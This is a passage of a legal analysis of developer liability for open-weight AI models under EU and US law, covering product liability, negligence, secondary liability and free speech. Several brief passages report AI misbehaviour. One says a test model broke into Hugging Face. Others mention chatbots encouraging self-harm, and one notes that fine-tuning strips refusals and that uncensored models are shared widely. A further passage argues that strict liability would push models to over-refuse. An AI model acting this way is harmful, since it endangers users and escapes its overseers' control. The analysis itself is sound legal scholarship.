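If a defective product and another person's act together cause harm, Article 13 bars courts from reducing the manufacturer's liability because of that act. The injured person can claim the full amount from any liable manufacturer, which can then try to recover part of it from the others. A court may reduce the award only if the injured person, or someone they are responsible for, was at fault. The article applies only if the product was defective, so a developer can still argue that the other person's act, not a defect, caused the harm.

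Under Article 15, a developer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit this liability to an injured person. An "as is" clause therefore does not protect the developer, even if the injured person clicked "I accept". National law cannot cap the amount either. Businesses can still agree among themselves who will ultimately bear the cost.

The directive protects only individuals, not companies. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property unless the owner used it exclusively for work. It also covers lost data, unless anyone used the data for professional purposes.

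People whose losses the new law does not cover, or whose claim is against a developer protected by the open-source exclusion, can still bring contract or fault-based claims under national law, which Article 2(4) preserves. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. For now, what an injured person has to prove depends on each country's ordinary law.

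### Cases A, B and C under European law

Suppose the three cases happen in a member state that has written the directive into national law, and that a company released the weights after 8 December 2026 to promote its paid services.

The teenager in Case A has a strong claim, and probably a better one than in most American states. The release was commercial and nobody modified the weights, so any defect was there from the start, and the developer has no defence based on having given up control. A lonely sixteen-year-old confiding in a family's AI assistant is the kind of foreseeable behaviour that recital 31 covers. The developer cannot rely on its disclaimer. Nor can it pay less because the parent failed to supervise the conversations, since the parent is a third party for whom the teenager is not responsible. It can still argue that weights are not software, or that the model was as safe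 as the public could expect. If a non-commercial consortium had released the weights under a fully open licence, the teenager would have no claim against it under the directive and would have to prove fault under national law.

In Case B, the patient can probably claim compensation from the university. The university turned a general-purpose model into a diagnostic tool and put it to use in a hospital, which looks like a substantial modification. It may also count as a manufacturer because it developed the tool for its own use. Public funding would not exempt it. A modifier has a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product it did not affect, but fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so the university may struggle to identify such a part.

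The patient's claim against the developer depends on when the defect arose. The developer has to prove that the defect probably did not exist at release, whereas an American patient usually has to prove that it did. If the original weights produce the right diagnosis from the patient's records, the developer should have a defence under the narrower reading of control. Under the literal reading, an MIT licence would authorise the fine-tuning and remove that defence, while a licence that banned medical uses might preserve it. If the original weights make the same mistake, the patient still has to show that the public is entitled to expect reliable diagnoses from a general-purpose model. If the patient succeeds, the developer cannot reduce the award by blaming the university's poor testing or the doctor's trust in the answer.

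The company in Case C has no claim under the directive, because it is not a natural person and it lost business equipment and data. If the attack also destroyed an employee's own laptop, the employee could claim, unless they used it exclusively for work. The employee would have to show that the model was defective at release because anyone could cheaply train away its refusals. The developer would reply that no developer knows how to prevent this, that the attack was unlawful, and that the licence did not authorise it, and would probably win. The company would have to sue under national fault law and prove that the developer was careless.

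## Is the developer negligent when someone else misuses or modifies the weights?

An injured person can bring a negligence claim even if weights are not a product and the developer gave them away without any commercial motive. No American court appears to have ruled on such a claim against the developer of an open-weight model. The best-known lawsuits, against OpenAI and Character.AI, concern hosted models. Judges would have to reason from older cases, such as those about anthrax, handguns and car keys, in which courts reached different results.

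### The duty to take care, and other people's wrongs

Under section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owe reasonable care to those they endanger. Publishing weights is the developer's own conduct, so the duty can cover it. Judges can exempt a whole category of cases for strong policy reasons. Developers would gain a lot from an exemption, because a no-duty ruling ends a lawsuit early, while a jury usually decides whether the defendant was careful enough.

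Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else, so a developer could be careless even if it was the user who hurt someone. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) gives the example of Owen, who hands his car keys to Duncan, knowing that Duncan is very drunk. Duncan then runs down Petra. Owen was careless towards Petra even though Duncan was driving.

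Section 19 establishes only that helping to make another person's wrong possible can be negligent. Lending a car to a sober friend makes bad driving possible, and hardly anyone would call that negligent. Whether the conduct is negligent depends on how likely and how serious the harm was, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent.

### When a crime breaks the chain

A careless developer may still escape liability if a later act counts as a superseding cause. Under section 448 of the older Restatement (Second), a deliberate crime normally counts as one, unless the careless person should have realised that they were creating an opportunity someone might take. California follows this rule, and its standard jury instructions, CACI (2003), require the defendant to prove, among other things, that it could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to exploit the situation to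 commit this type of crime.

Section 449 covers conduct that is careless because of the danger of a crime. A hotel clerk who gives a stranger the key to a guest's room is careless because the stranger might rob the guest, so it would make no sense for the robbery to excuse the hotel.

The Third Restatement drops the term "superseding cause" but, according to a torts textbook on Open Casebook, reaches much the same results. Under its section 34, a careless person is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. Suppose a developer skips its tests for hacking ability, and a criminal uses the model to break into a company's network. The break-in results from the risk the tests were meant to detect. If the criminal instead uses the model to write love letters that lure a victim to a robbery, the harm does not result from that risk, so skipping the tests would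 not make the developer liable for it.

A careless modification is even less likely than a crime to break the chain of causation. Under California's instruction on other people's negligence, also in CACI and based on Stewart v. Cox (1961), someone's later carelessness does not relieve the first careless person of responsibility if a reasonable observer would not have found it highly extraordinary. Inadequate testing of a fine-tuned model is hardly extraordinary. If someone fine-tunes a model badly, the developer's better defense is that it was careful itself.

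### Anthrax, handguns and car keys

In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax, and Robert Stevens, who worked for a media company in Florida, died after inhaling it. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute. She alleged that the anthrax came from one of their laboratories and that samples had gone missing from the Army's laboratory as early as 1992. The defendants replied that they had no duty to protect a stranger from an unknown criminal. Four justices of the Florida Supreme Court held, over one dissent, in *United States of America, Et Al. v. Maureen Stevens, Etc* (2008) that a laboratory handling such material owes the general public a duty of reasonable care to keep others from intercepting it.

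Florida recognises a duty wherever someone's conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk", and the duty grows with the danger. The laboratories had chosen to work with anthrax, so the majority treated the claim as being about a danger the laboratories had created, not a failure to rescue. The justices stressed that people could do almost nothing to protect themselves once the anthrax was released. They decided only that the widow could pursue her lawsuit. Nobody had yet proved where the anthrax came from or that either laboratory had been careless.

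Ramakrishnan cites this case to argue that a developer could be liable if it guarded its weights badly and a thief used them to kill people. Publishing weights differs from losing them to theft, but it is unclear whether that makes the developer more or less likely to be liable. A developer that publishes a model creates the risk more plainly than a laboratory that is robbed, but publication also benefits many people, unlike the theft of anthrax.

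A federal court in Florida may soon have to apply these ideas to a hosted model. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company argues that it could not have known the shooter's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The developer of a downloaded model could make the same argument more easily, since it sees none of its users' conversations.

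New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, took a narrower view of duty in *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001). Relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers, arguing that careless distribution had fed an illegal market. Stephen Fox, whom a friend had shot and permanently disabled, joined them. The police never found the gun, but the friend had apparently bought it from the boot of a car. A jury found 15 manufacturers negligent and awarded damages to Fox and his mother against three of them. The Court of Appeals held that the manufacturers had owed the victims no duty of care in how they marketed and distributed guns.

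The New York judges said that foreseeability alone does not create a duty. They worried that thousands of shooting victims might sue. They also noted that the guns were not defective, and that distributors, dealers, buyers and perhaps thieves stood between a manufacturer and a shooting. The victims had not shown that different marketing would have prevented their injuries, and the reforms they proposed would have cut off many law-abiding dealers and buyers.

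The court left room for a claim based on negligent entrustment, the rule that makes Owen liable for handing over his keys. A person must not give something dangerous to someone they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it. A manufacturer might break this rule if it kept supplying a distributor that it knew sold heavily to traffickers. A lower New York court later let a shooting victim named Williams pursue a claim. The New York Appellate Digest explains that the judges distinguished *Hamilton* because the victims there could not connect particular manufacturers to the criminals. Williams alleged that the defendants had sold a trafficker's front man the gun used to shoot him. A 2005 federal law bars most lawsuits against gun companies over criminal misuse, but Congress has given AI developers no similar protection.

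Judges also hesitate to find a duty in everyday trade. Comment h to section 19, which Ramakrishnan quotes, gives the example of car dealers. Dealers can expect some customers to drive badly, but courts have held that they need not check whether a buyer has a valid licence.

| | Duty? | What the defendant knew | Cost of the proposed precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax laboratory | Yes | Samples had already gone missing, according to the widow | Better security and staff checks |
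| Owner who lends car keys to a drunk | Yes | This driver was drunk | Almost nothing |
| Gun makers in *Hamilton* | No | Some guns reach criminals, but not through which dealers | Lawful dealers and buyers lose access |
| Car dealers | No | Some buyers drive dangerously | Checks on every customer in an ordinary trade |

How specific the defendant's knowledge was and how much useful activity a duty would restrict mattered more in these cases than the severity of the harm. Severity alone doesn't explain the results, since guns and cars also kill people. The relationship between the parties mattered in New York, where a defendant generally has no duty to control strangers. But in Florida, the widow could sue the laboratories even though she was a stranger to them.

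A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download knows almost nothing about the people who take it, so negligent entrustment will rarely apply. But the developer may well know what the model can do. If its own tests showed that the model could guide a beginner through making a deadly virus, a court would have good reason to treat the developer like the anthrax laboratory. If the model just helps people write emails, some of which will be fraudulent, the developer looks more like a car dealer. Models that help with cyberattacks fall somewhere in between. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) expects states to disagree about liability for misuse of AI, as they have about the liability of gun makers.

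### Does generosity earn immunity?

Many people in software assume that nobody can sue over something they received for free. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, traces this assumption to charitable immunity, a discredited rule that protected charities from negligence claims. American courts had largely abandoned it by the later twentieth century. A nurse who carelessly burns a patient does as much harm in a charitable hospital as in a commercial one. Choi accepts that publishing a model can be generous and useful, but denies that this excuses the publisher from taking care.

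*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated software with donated food and blood. Under judge-made law, someone who gives away bad food gets no special protection for having meant well. Legislatures have added limited protection. For example, a 1996 federal law shields people who donate food in good faith unless they were grossly negligent or meant to cause harm. A developer that wants similar protection would have to persuade a legislature to grant it.

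One objection is that volunteers will stop sharing their work if a mistake could cost them their savings. Food is also an imperfect comparison, because a soup kitchen feeds a few hundred people while millions may download the same file. Choi acknowledges that liability is harder to enforce when contributions are unpaid and often anonymous, and that open-source communities have traditionally not penalised careless work.

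The objection is strongest for hobbyists. Negligence law already makes some allowance for them because reasonable care depends on the circumstances. Jurors would not expect a student who posts a small fine-tuned model to test it as OpenAI would. Companies can afford tests and insurance, but liability could also discourage them from releasing weights, since a company that earns little from a free model loses little by keeping the next one on its servers. That is a reason for judges to give real weight to the benefits of publication when they decide what care requires, or for legislatures to protect developers that test properly, but it doesn't justify protecting developers that tested nothing.

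### Should a careful developer have to pay?

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for misuse even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan objects that this would punish developers for making models useful. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. The developer would owe damages because its model taught well.

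His broader point is that a developer receives only part of the benefit its model creates but would have to pay for all of the harm, so it would train the model to refuse too many requests. For example, if it had to pay whenever someone used information about safe doses of a medicine to hurt themselves, it might stop the model from answering all questions about doses. The problem is worse when the developer gives the model away, because it then receives even less of the benefit.

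Some scholars would limit strict liability to extreme dangers. American law already imposes it for "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, which remain dangerous however careful everyone is. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes treating advanced AI the same way. He points out that in July 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Under his proposal, jurors would not have to work out what careful AI development looks like. He concedes that courts have usually reserved this kind of liability for physical harm, not stolen data.

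Porcaro suggests holding both the company that hosts a model and its user liable. That would do little for people injured by a downloaded copy, since in Case C the host may be the criminal. Courts have also generally refused to impose this form of strict liability on people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that it typically ends once the object has left the maker's control. Releasing the weights therefore does help the developer avoid this form of liability.

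Law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with dangers that nobody knows how to prevent. If a model behaves in a way current science could neither predict nor stop, a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have declined to release the model. Pennsylvania's highest court reasoned similarly in Lance v. Wyeth (2014), holding that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan also found no lawsuit in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

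A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The law covers the university in Case B as well as the original developer. But it creates no new duty, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that other people were at fault. A developer sued in California over Case C could therefore argue that the criminal was responsible, but not that the model acted autonomously.

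Weil would also deal with AI's benefits separately, through public subsidies, so that strict liability does not discourage useful work. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles a risky but useful request, because the developer would receive the same subsidy if the model refused. This seems right, and it makes negligence the better rule for most misuse. Weil's point that negligence can be hard to prove is stronger.

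### Proving carelessness and cause without logs

Even when a developer cannot track downloaded copies, its own carelessness is not much harder to prove, because most of the evidence is in records from before release, such as test results and internal messages. An injured person can demand these records once a lawsuit is under way. Jurors also do not need to understand how the weights produce an answer. Ramakrishnan points out that jurors can judge a carmaker by its policies and its cars' accident record.

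When a model plainly malfunctions, for instance by urging a child to commit suicide, he would make proof easier still by letting jurors infer from the behaviour alone that the developer had been careless. This is a proposal, not settled law, and it would help plaintiffs less with a fine-tuned model, because the fine-tuning might have caused the behaviour.

Causation is harder to prove, because the developer has no logs to show whether an attacker used its model. Ramakrishnan warns that this gives developers a perverse incentive to publish weights instead of hosting them. He argues that negligence law somewhat offsets this incentive, because jurors may find it careless to choose the riskier form of release without a good reason. But the threat of liability will do little to deter developers if victims can rarely prove enough about causation to reach a jury.

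The victim must also show that the developer's carelessness made a difference. Weil argues that this will defeat many claims, because it is hard to prove that a skipped test would have revealed the fault and changed what the developer did. Ramakrishnan thinks judges will be flexible, as they have been before. In Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), doctors at a naval hospital prescribed a woman twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. A federal appeals court allowed the trial judge to infer that the excess dose had caused the disease, reasoning that an overdose is careless precisely because it makes such harm more likely.

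California's highest court went further in Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel (1970). A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. The court required the motel to prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A victim could compare the missing lifeguard to the missing logs. But state law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or post a warning, and no law requires a developer to host its model, so the comparison works only if publishing the weights was careless.

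Judges are less likely to help a victim who cannot identify the model involved. In *Hamilton*, the trial judge let the jury divide damages among the gun makers by market share, so Beretta, with about 6 per cent of the market, would pay about 6 per cent of the damages. The New York Court of Appeals rejected this because guns are not interchangeable and the makers had not all behaved alike. Open-weight models and their developers' precautions also differ.

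### Dividing the damages

When several people contribute to an injury, jurors usually assign each a percentage of the fault. States differ on whether the injured person can collect the full award from one of them. Suppose jurors award $600,000 for medical bills and lost earnings and $400,000 for pain and suffering. They assign 20 per cent of the fault to the developer, 50 per cent to the company that fine-tuned the model and 30 per cent to the user.

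| Rule | The most the developer could have to pay |
|---|---|
| Each defendant is liable for the whole award | $1,000,000 |
| California: the whole of the financial losses, but only a share of the pain and suffering | $680,000 |
| Each defendant is liable only for its own share | $200,000 |

A developer that pays more than its share of the damages can try to recover the difference from the other liable parties. With open weights, those parties may be anonymous or have no money, so which liability rule applies could matter more to the developer than the size of its share.

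States also disagree about whether a careless defendant can shift blame to a criminal. In Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter (1991), jurors put 75 per cent of the fault on a man who had attacked a customer outside a bar and 20 per cent on the bar. A California appeals court let the bar pay only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. In Merrill Crossings v. McDonald (1997), Florida's highest court did not let Wal-Mart and its landlord reduce their liability by blaming a gunman who had shot a customer in the car park, because they had a duty to guard against that kind of crime. Florida's legislature changed the rule for property owners in 2023, but not for AI developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures clarify how developers and others should share damages for harm involving AI.

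### Negligence in the three cases

The teenager in Case A has a good claim if the developer did not properly test how the model handles conversations about self-harm. The claim does not require a commercial release, so a public consortium could be liable as well as a company. The developer might argue that the teenager's own act broke the chain of causation, as courts traditionally said of suicide. That argument is weaker if the developer was careless because it ignored the risk that the model would encourage self-harm. The developer might also blame an earlier mental illness, as OpenAI has done in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The lack of logs may not matter much, because the family's computer may still hold the conversations and experts can test identical weights.

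In Case B, the patient has a strong claim against the university and probably a weak one against the developer. Ramakrishnan discusses a university that carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts any court would hold the developer liable unless it had some reason to suspect the university would be careless. The developer in Case B did not even know the university had the model. The patient would have to identify a mistake the developer itself made, such as leaving a known risk of fine-tuning out of the model card. If the patient can prove that, the university's poor testing probably would not break the chain of causation, though jurors would probably assign the university most of the fault.

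The company in Case C would struggle at almost every step. A court that follows *Hamilton* might find no duty, but a court that follows the Florida anthrax case might find a duty if the developer knew its model was unusually good at hacking. If there was a duty, the attack would probably not break the chain of causation, because criminal hacking is an obvious reason to take care. The company would still have to prove that publishing the model was unreasonable despite its benefits, that the attacker used this model, and that the attack would not have happened without it. If the attacker could have done the same damage with another free model, the claim would probably fail.

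## Does supplying a general-purpose model make the developer a party to the user's wrong?

A victim can also try to hold the developer liable for what the user did, rather than for its own carelessness. Lawyers call this secondary liability, and it covers people who help with, encourage or profit from another person's wrong. Much of the American case law on technology suppliers comes from copyright, because film studios and record companies have spent fifty years suing the makers of tools that people use to copy. These cases mostly favour a developer that has published a model with many lawful uses, and sometimes favour it more than a developer that still hosts its model.

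### Three routes to liability for someone else's wrong

A person who knowingly helps a wrongdoer can be liable along with them. American lawyers call this aiding and abetting. A getaway driver who waits for bank robbers is liable, but a taxi driver who takes them home without knowing what they did is not.

*Inducement* means encouraging someone to commit a wrong. A company that advertised its lock picks to burglars could be liable for burglaries by customers it had never met.

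Under copyright law, a person can also be vicariously liable for profiting from a wrong they could have stopped. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives the example of an entertainment venue whose performers play music without permission. The owner can be liable without knowing about the infringement, but only if they profit directly from it and have the right and ability to supervise the performers.

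### From video recorders to internet access

Universal and Disney sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. In Sony v. Universal (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable for customers' infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful uses. Recording a programme to watch later was one such use. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, points out that Sony had no involvement with its customers after the sale. It knew that some of them would infringe but not which ones.

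Napster remained involved after people installed its software. They copied music from one another's computers but found the songs through an index on Napster's servers. In A&M Records v. Napster (2001), a federal appeals court held that the record companies would probably win. Napster could be liable for contributing to infringement if it knew of specific infringing files and did nothing. It could also be vicariously liable because it was able to search its index and bar users but failed to do so. Napster shut down because it could not comply with the resulting court order.

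Grokster and StreamCast offered file-sharing software without a central index. Once someone had downloaded it, the companies could not control what that person did with it. A federal appeals court ruled for them because the software, like the Betamax, had lawful uses. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in MGM v. Grokster (2005) because there was evidence that the companies wanted people to infringe copyright. They had courted former Napster users, had not tried to develop filters, and earned more advertising revenue as use of the software increased. The Court added that the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself. Giving up control therefore doesn't protect a supplier that encouraged the wrong.

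In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the US Supreme Court narrowed the law further. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, an agent for the record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement on particular connections. In that time, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

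The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that customers infringe and failing to stop them is not enough.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but objected that the Court had ruled out liability for ordinary aiding and abetting. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could sell an internet connection without risking liability to a customer who said a rival had cut him off for years of piracy. Ochoa also thinks the majority overlooked the difference between a product and a service. Sony could not have learned which buyers were infringing, whereas Cox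 had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and could have ended it.

After *Cox*, a company that hosts a model has much of the protection that Sony had. The New York Times abandoned its contributory infringement claim against OpenAI (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026). But continuing contact still carries some risk. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* (2026) describes a case in which a photographer alleged that Twitter had ignored more than a hundred notices about specific images. A trial judge let the claims proceed, reasoning that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement.

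*Cox* also did not change the law on vicarious liability. An appeals court had already rejected the vicarious claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed. Film studios are still pursuing a vicarious claim against Midjourney, which hosts an image generator. According to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026), the studios argued in August that Midjourney's request for judgment did not address that claim.

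### Terrorist videos and smuggled guns

For wrongs other than copyright infringement, a plaintiff can still sue for aiding and abetting. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money and had not done enough to remove it. The US Supreme Court held that a helper is liable only if it consciously and culpably takes part in the wrong so as to help it succeed. The claim failed because the platforms had given the group no special treatment and their connection to the attack was too remote.

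In Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos (2025), Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. The US Supreme Court had little doubt that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped with. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and they treated lawbreakers no differently from anyone else. The Court held that indifference to other people's crimes does not amount to aiding those crimes.

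Both decisions interpreted federal statutes, so state judges need not follow them when applying state law. But they drew on old common-law principles, and many state judges will probably find the decisions persuasive. Under those principles, a supplier that knows enough can still be liable. Sotomayor gave the example of someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. A court may treat that supplier as having intended the shooting.

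German law reaches a similar result. Section 830 of the Civil Code makes a helper jointly liable with the wrongdoer, but courts apply it only if the helper knew of the wrong at least in outline and intended to further it.

### Why letting go usually helps the developer

| | The developer hosts the model | Someone has downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing help | Logs or complaints may reveal what a particular user is planning | The developer usually knows neither the user nor the plan |
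| Inducement | Depends on what the developer encouraged | Depends on what the developer encouraged |
| Profiting from a wrong it could have stopped | The developer can close the account and may charge for each request | The developer cannot stop the user and usually earns nothing from them |

A developer that publishes weights is in much the same position as Sony after it sold a recorder. It may be less exposed to vicarious liability than Sony, which earned money from each sale, although some developers charge large companies for using published weights. A vicarious claim would be more plausible if a developer took a share of the revenue from a service that it knew was infringing and could cancel the service's licence. Even then, cancelling the licence might not stop the infringement, because the service would still have the weights.

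A developer can improve its legal position by making sure it never finds out what users do, which may seem wrong. Patent law partly addresses this through the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which, Ochoa explains, a company counts as knowing about infringement if it believes infringement is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. A victim could argue that a developer published its weights to avoid seeing misuse. That would usually be hard to prove, because developers have other reasons to publish, such as attracting customers. An internal message recommending publication because "we won't have logs" would make the argument much stronger.

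### What removes the protection

Advertising a model for unlawful use can make the developer liable, even if the model has many lawful uses. MiniMax, a Chinese company, promoted its hosted video generator with clips of superheroes owned by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that a trial judge found that this was enough for the studios to pursue an inducement claim. The judge's reasoning did not depend on MiniMax hosting the model, so a developer that promoted downloadable weights in the same way would face the same claim.

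A supplier can also lose protection by building a component that has only unlawful uses, even if the larger product is mostly lawful. In Nazemian v. NVIDIA, authors complained about scripts in a toolkit that NVIDIA distributes for training language models. The scripts allegedly only downloaded and prepared a collection of text that included pirated books. NVIDIA replied that the toolkit had many legitimate uses. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, a trial judge considered the scripts separately from the rest of the toolkit in May 2026 and let the claim continue. The allegations remain unproven.

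The same approach could apply to a small file of extra weights that adapts a general-purpose image model to make sexual pictures of one real person. The general model's lawful uses would not protect whoever made and shared that file. But a model that merely refuses fewer requests than its competitors has many lawful uses. Under *Grokster*, weak safeguards alone do not prove that the developer wanted people to break the law, though they could support other evidence, such as posts recommending the model to fraudsters.

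### Lawsuits over distributed image models

The leading American case about a published model is Andersen v. Stability AI. Artists sued Stability AI and Runway over Stable Diffusion, which was trained on billions of pictures from the internet. They also sued two companies that offered image generators to the public. The artists alleged that Stability and Runway had induced infringement by distributing the model.

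In August 2024 Judge William Orrick refused to dismiss the inducement claims. In his order, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2024), he distinguished the case from *Sony*. The artists alleged that Stable Diffusion was built largely on copyrighted works and that running it necessarily used copies or protected parts of them. Orrick also pointed to a statement by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of those images. Stability contends that the model reproduces training images only because of a glitch.

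The artists' inducement claim probably became harder to prove in March 2026. Under *Cox*, they must show that the companies encouraged infringement through specific acts or that Stable Diffusion has no substantial lawful use. People use it to draw imaginary landscapes, which looks lawful unless a court accepts that every use of the model copies the artists' work. Judge Orrick will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether to decide the case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

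The artists also have a claim that does not depend on what users did. If the weights contain copies of their pictures, the companies distributed those copies when they published the weights. Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability* (2024) explains that Orrick let this theory proceed too, even though the copies might exist only as mathematical representations. The claim is for direct infringement, so the developer need not have intended anyone else to infringe.

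European judges have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training material. In November 2025 an English trial judge held in Getty Images v Stability AI that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the photographs. She later allowed Getty to appeal. A week after her ruling, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics they had memorised. It also held that OpenAI, rather than the users who had typed simple prompts, was responsible for the lyrics the models reproduced.

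The company that held the Chinese rights to Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, sued the operator of a website that hosted users' modified image models. Users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman, used them to fine-tune a model, and shared the results so that others could generate new pictures. In 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the operator had not infringed directly, because users had supplied the pictures and trained the models. The court still found the operator liable because it should have known about such obvious copying of a famous character, earned money from the service, and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the infringement. An appeals court upheld the decision that December, along with damages of 30,000 yuan, about $4,000.

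The operator had built its service on an openly available model, and the rights holder did not sue that model's developer. This division of responsibility is sensible because the operator could see the Ultraman models on its own site and remove them, while the developer could do neither. A developer that runs a public gallery of fine-tuned versions of its model would be in the operator's position with respect to that gallery. An American court applying *Cox* might still reject a contributory claim on the same facts, because "should have known" is a much weaker standard than intent.

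### Are weights protected speech?

A developer might also argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the publication of weights. American courts extended some protection to source code in disputes over encryption software, including Junger v. Daley (2000). Unlike weights, however, source code is written partly for people to read. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. One Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech, while another, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, calls the free-speech objection to safety rules "quite weak".

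Even if weights are speech, the First Amendment does not protect every publisher that helps a criminal. In 1993 a hired killer in Maryland followed instructions in *Hit Man*, a murder manual published by Paladin, to kill a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. In Rice v. Paladin (1997), a federal appeals court let the victims' families sue Paladin for aiding and abetting. For the purposes of that ruling, Paladin had conceded that it intended to help criminals. Its insurers later settled the case.

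A model built and advertised for planning murders would resemble *Hit Man*, but a general-purpose model is closer to a chemistry textbook. The judges also warned that the First Amendment may sometimes bar holding publishers of information liable merely because misuse was foreseeable. If courts treated weights as speech, developers could also use this warning to defend against negligence claims. However, the judge in *Garcia* was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat even a chatbot's words as speech, and weights are even less like ordinary speech.

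### The three cases and the developer's own carelessness

Secondary liability does not fit Case A, because neither the parent nor the teenager wronged anyone. The teenager's complaint is about the model itself. In Case B, the university may have been careless, but the developer did not know about the university's project, encourage it or earn anything from it.

The company in Case C can point to a clear wrongdoer, but the developer would very probably defeat a claim that it aided the attack. Like the gun manufacturers, the developer knew that some people would misuse what it supplied, but not who they were. Although the licence's ban on cyberattacks did not stop the criminal, the ban and the model's refusals are evidence that the developer discouraged such attacks.

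Defeating that claim would not end the company's lawsuit, because the company can also sue over the developer's own conduct. In *Cox*, the US Supreme Court described secondary copyright liability as liability for another person's infringement. A negligence claim concerns what the developer did before the criminal obtained the model, such as skipping a test for hacking ability or publishing the weights despite an alarming result. The company would not have to show that the developer wanted the attack. Owen was careless when he gave Duncan the car keys, even though he did not want Duncan to run anyone down.

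A developer could object that allowing a negligence claim lets victims relabel a claim they have already lost. The objection is strong in copyright cases because federal law generally preempts state negligence claims over copying. It is weaker for damaged equipment or bodily injury, which negligence law has long covered even when someone else's wrong was the immediate cause. A developer that ignored its own test results could not defend itself by proving that it was merely indifferent to the danger, because indifference can be good evidence of negligence even though it falls short of the intent needed for aiding and abetting.

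## What can a developer foresee and prevent before release?

A negligence claim depends heavily on what the developer could have known before publishing the weights and what it could have done about it. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows fairly clearly that other people will be able to remove a model's safeguards. It is much less clear how dangerous the altered model will be, or how much danger is too much.

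### Safeguards that others can remove

No developer can reasonably expect a published model's refusals to stay in place. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make removing them burdensome. They report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

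Few attackers need the skill to strip a model's safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can do it and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The largest models are a partial exception because of the equipment they need.

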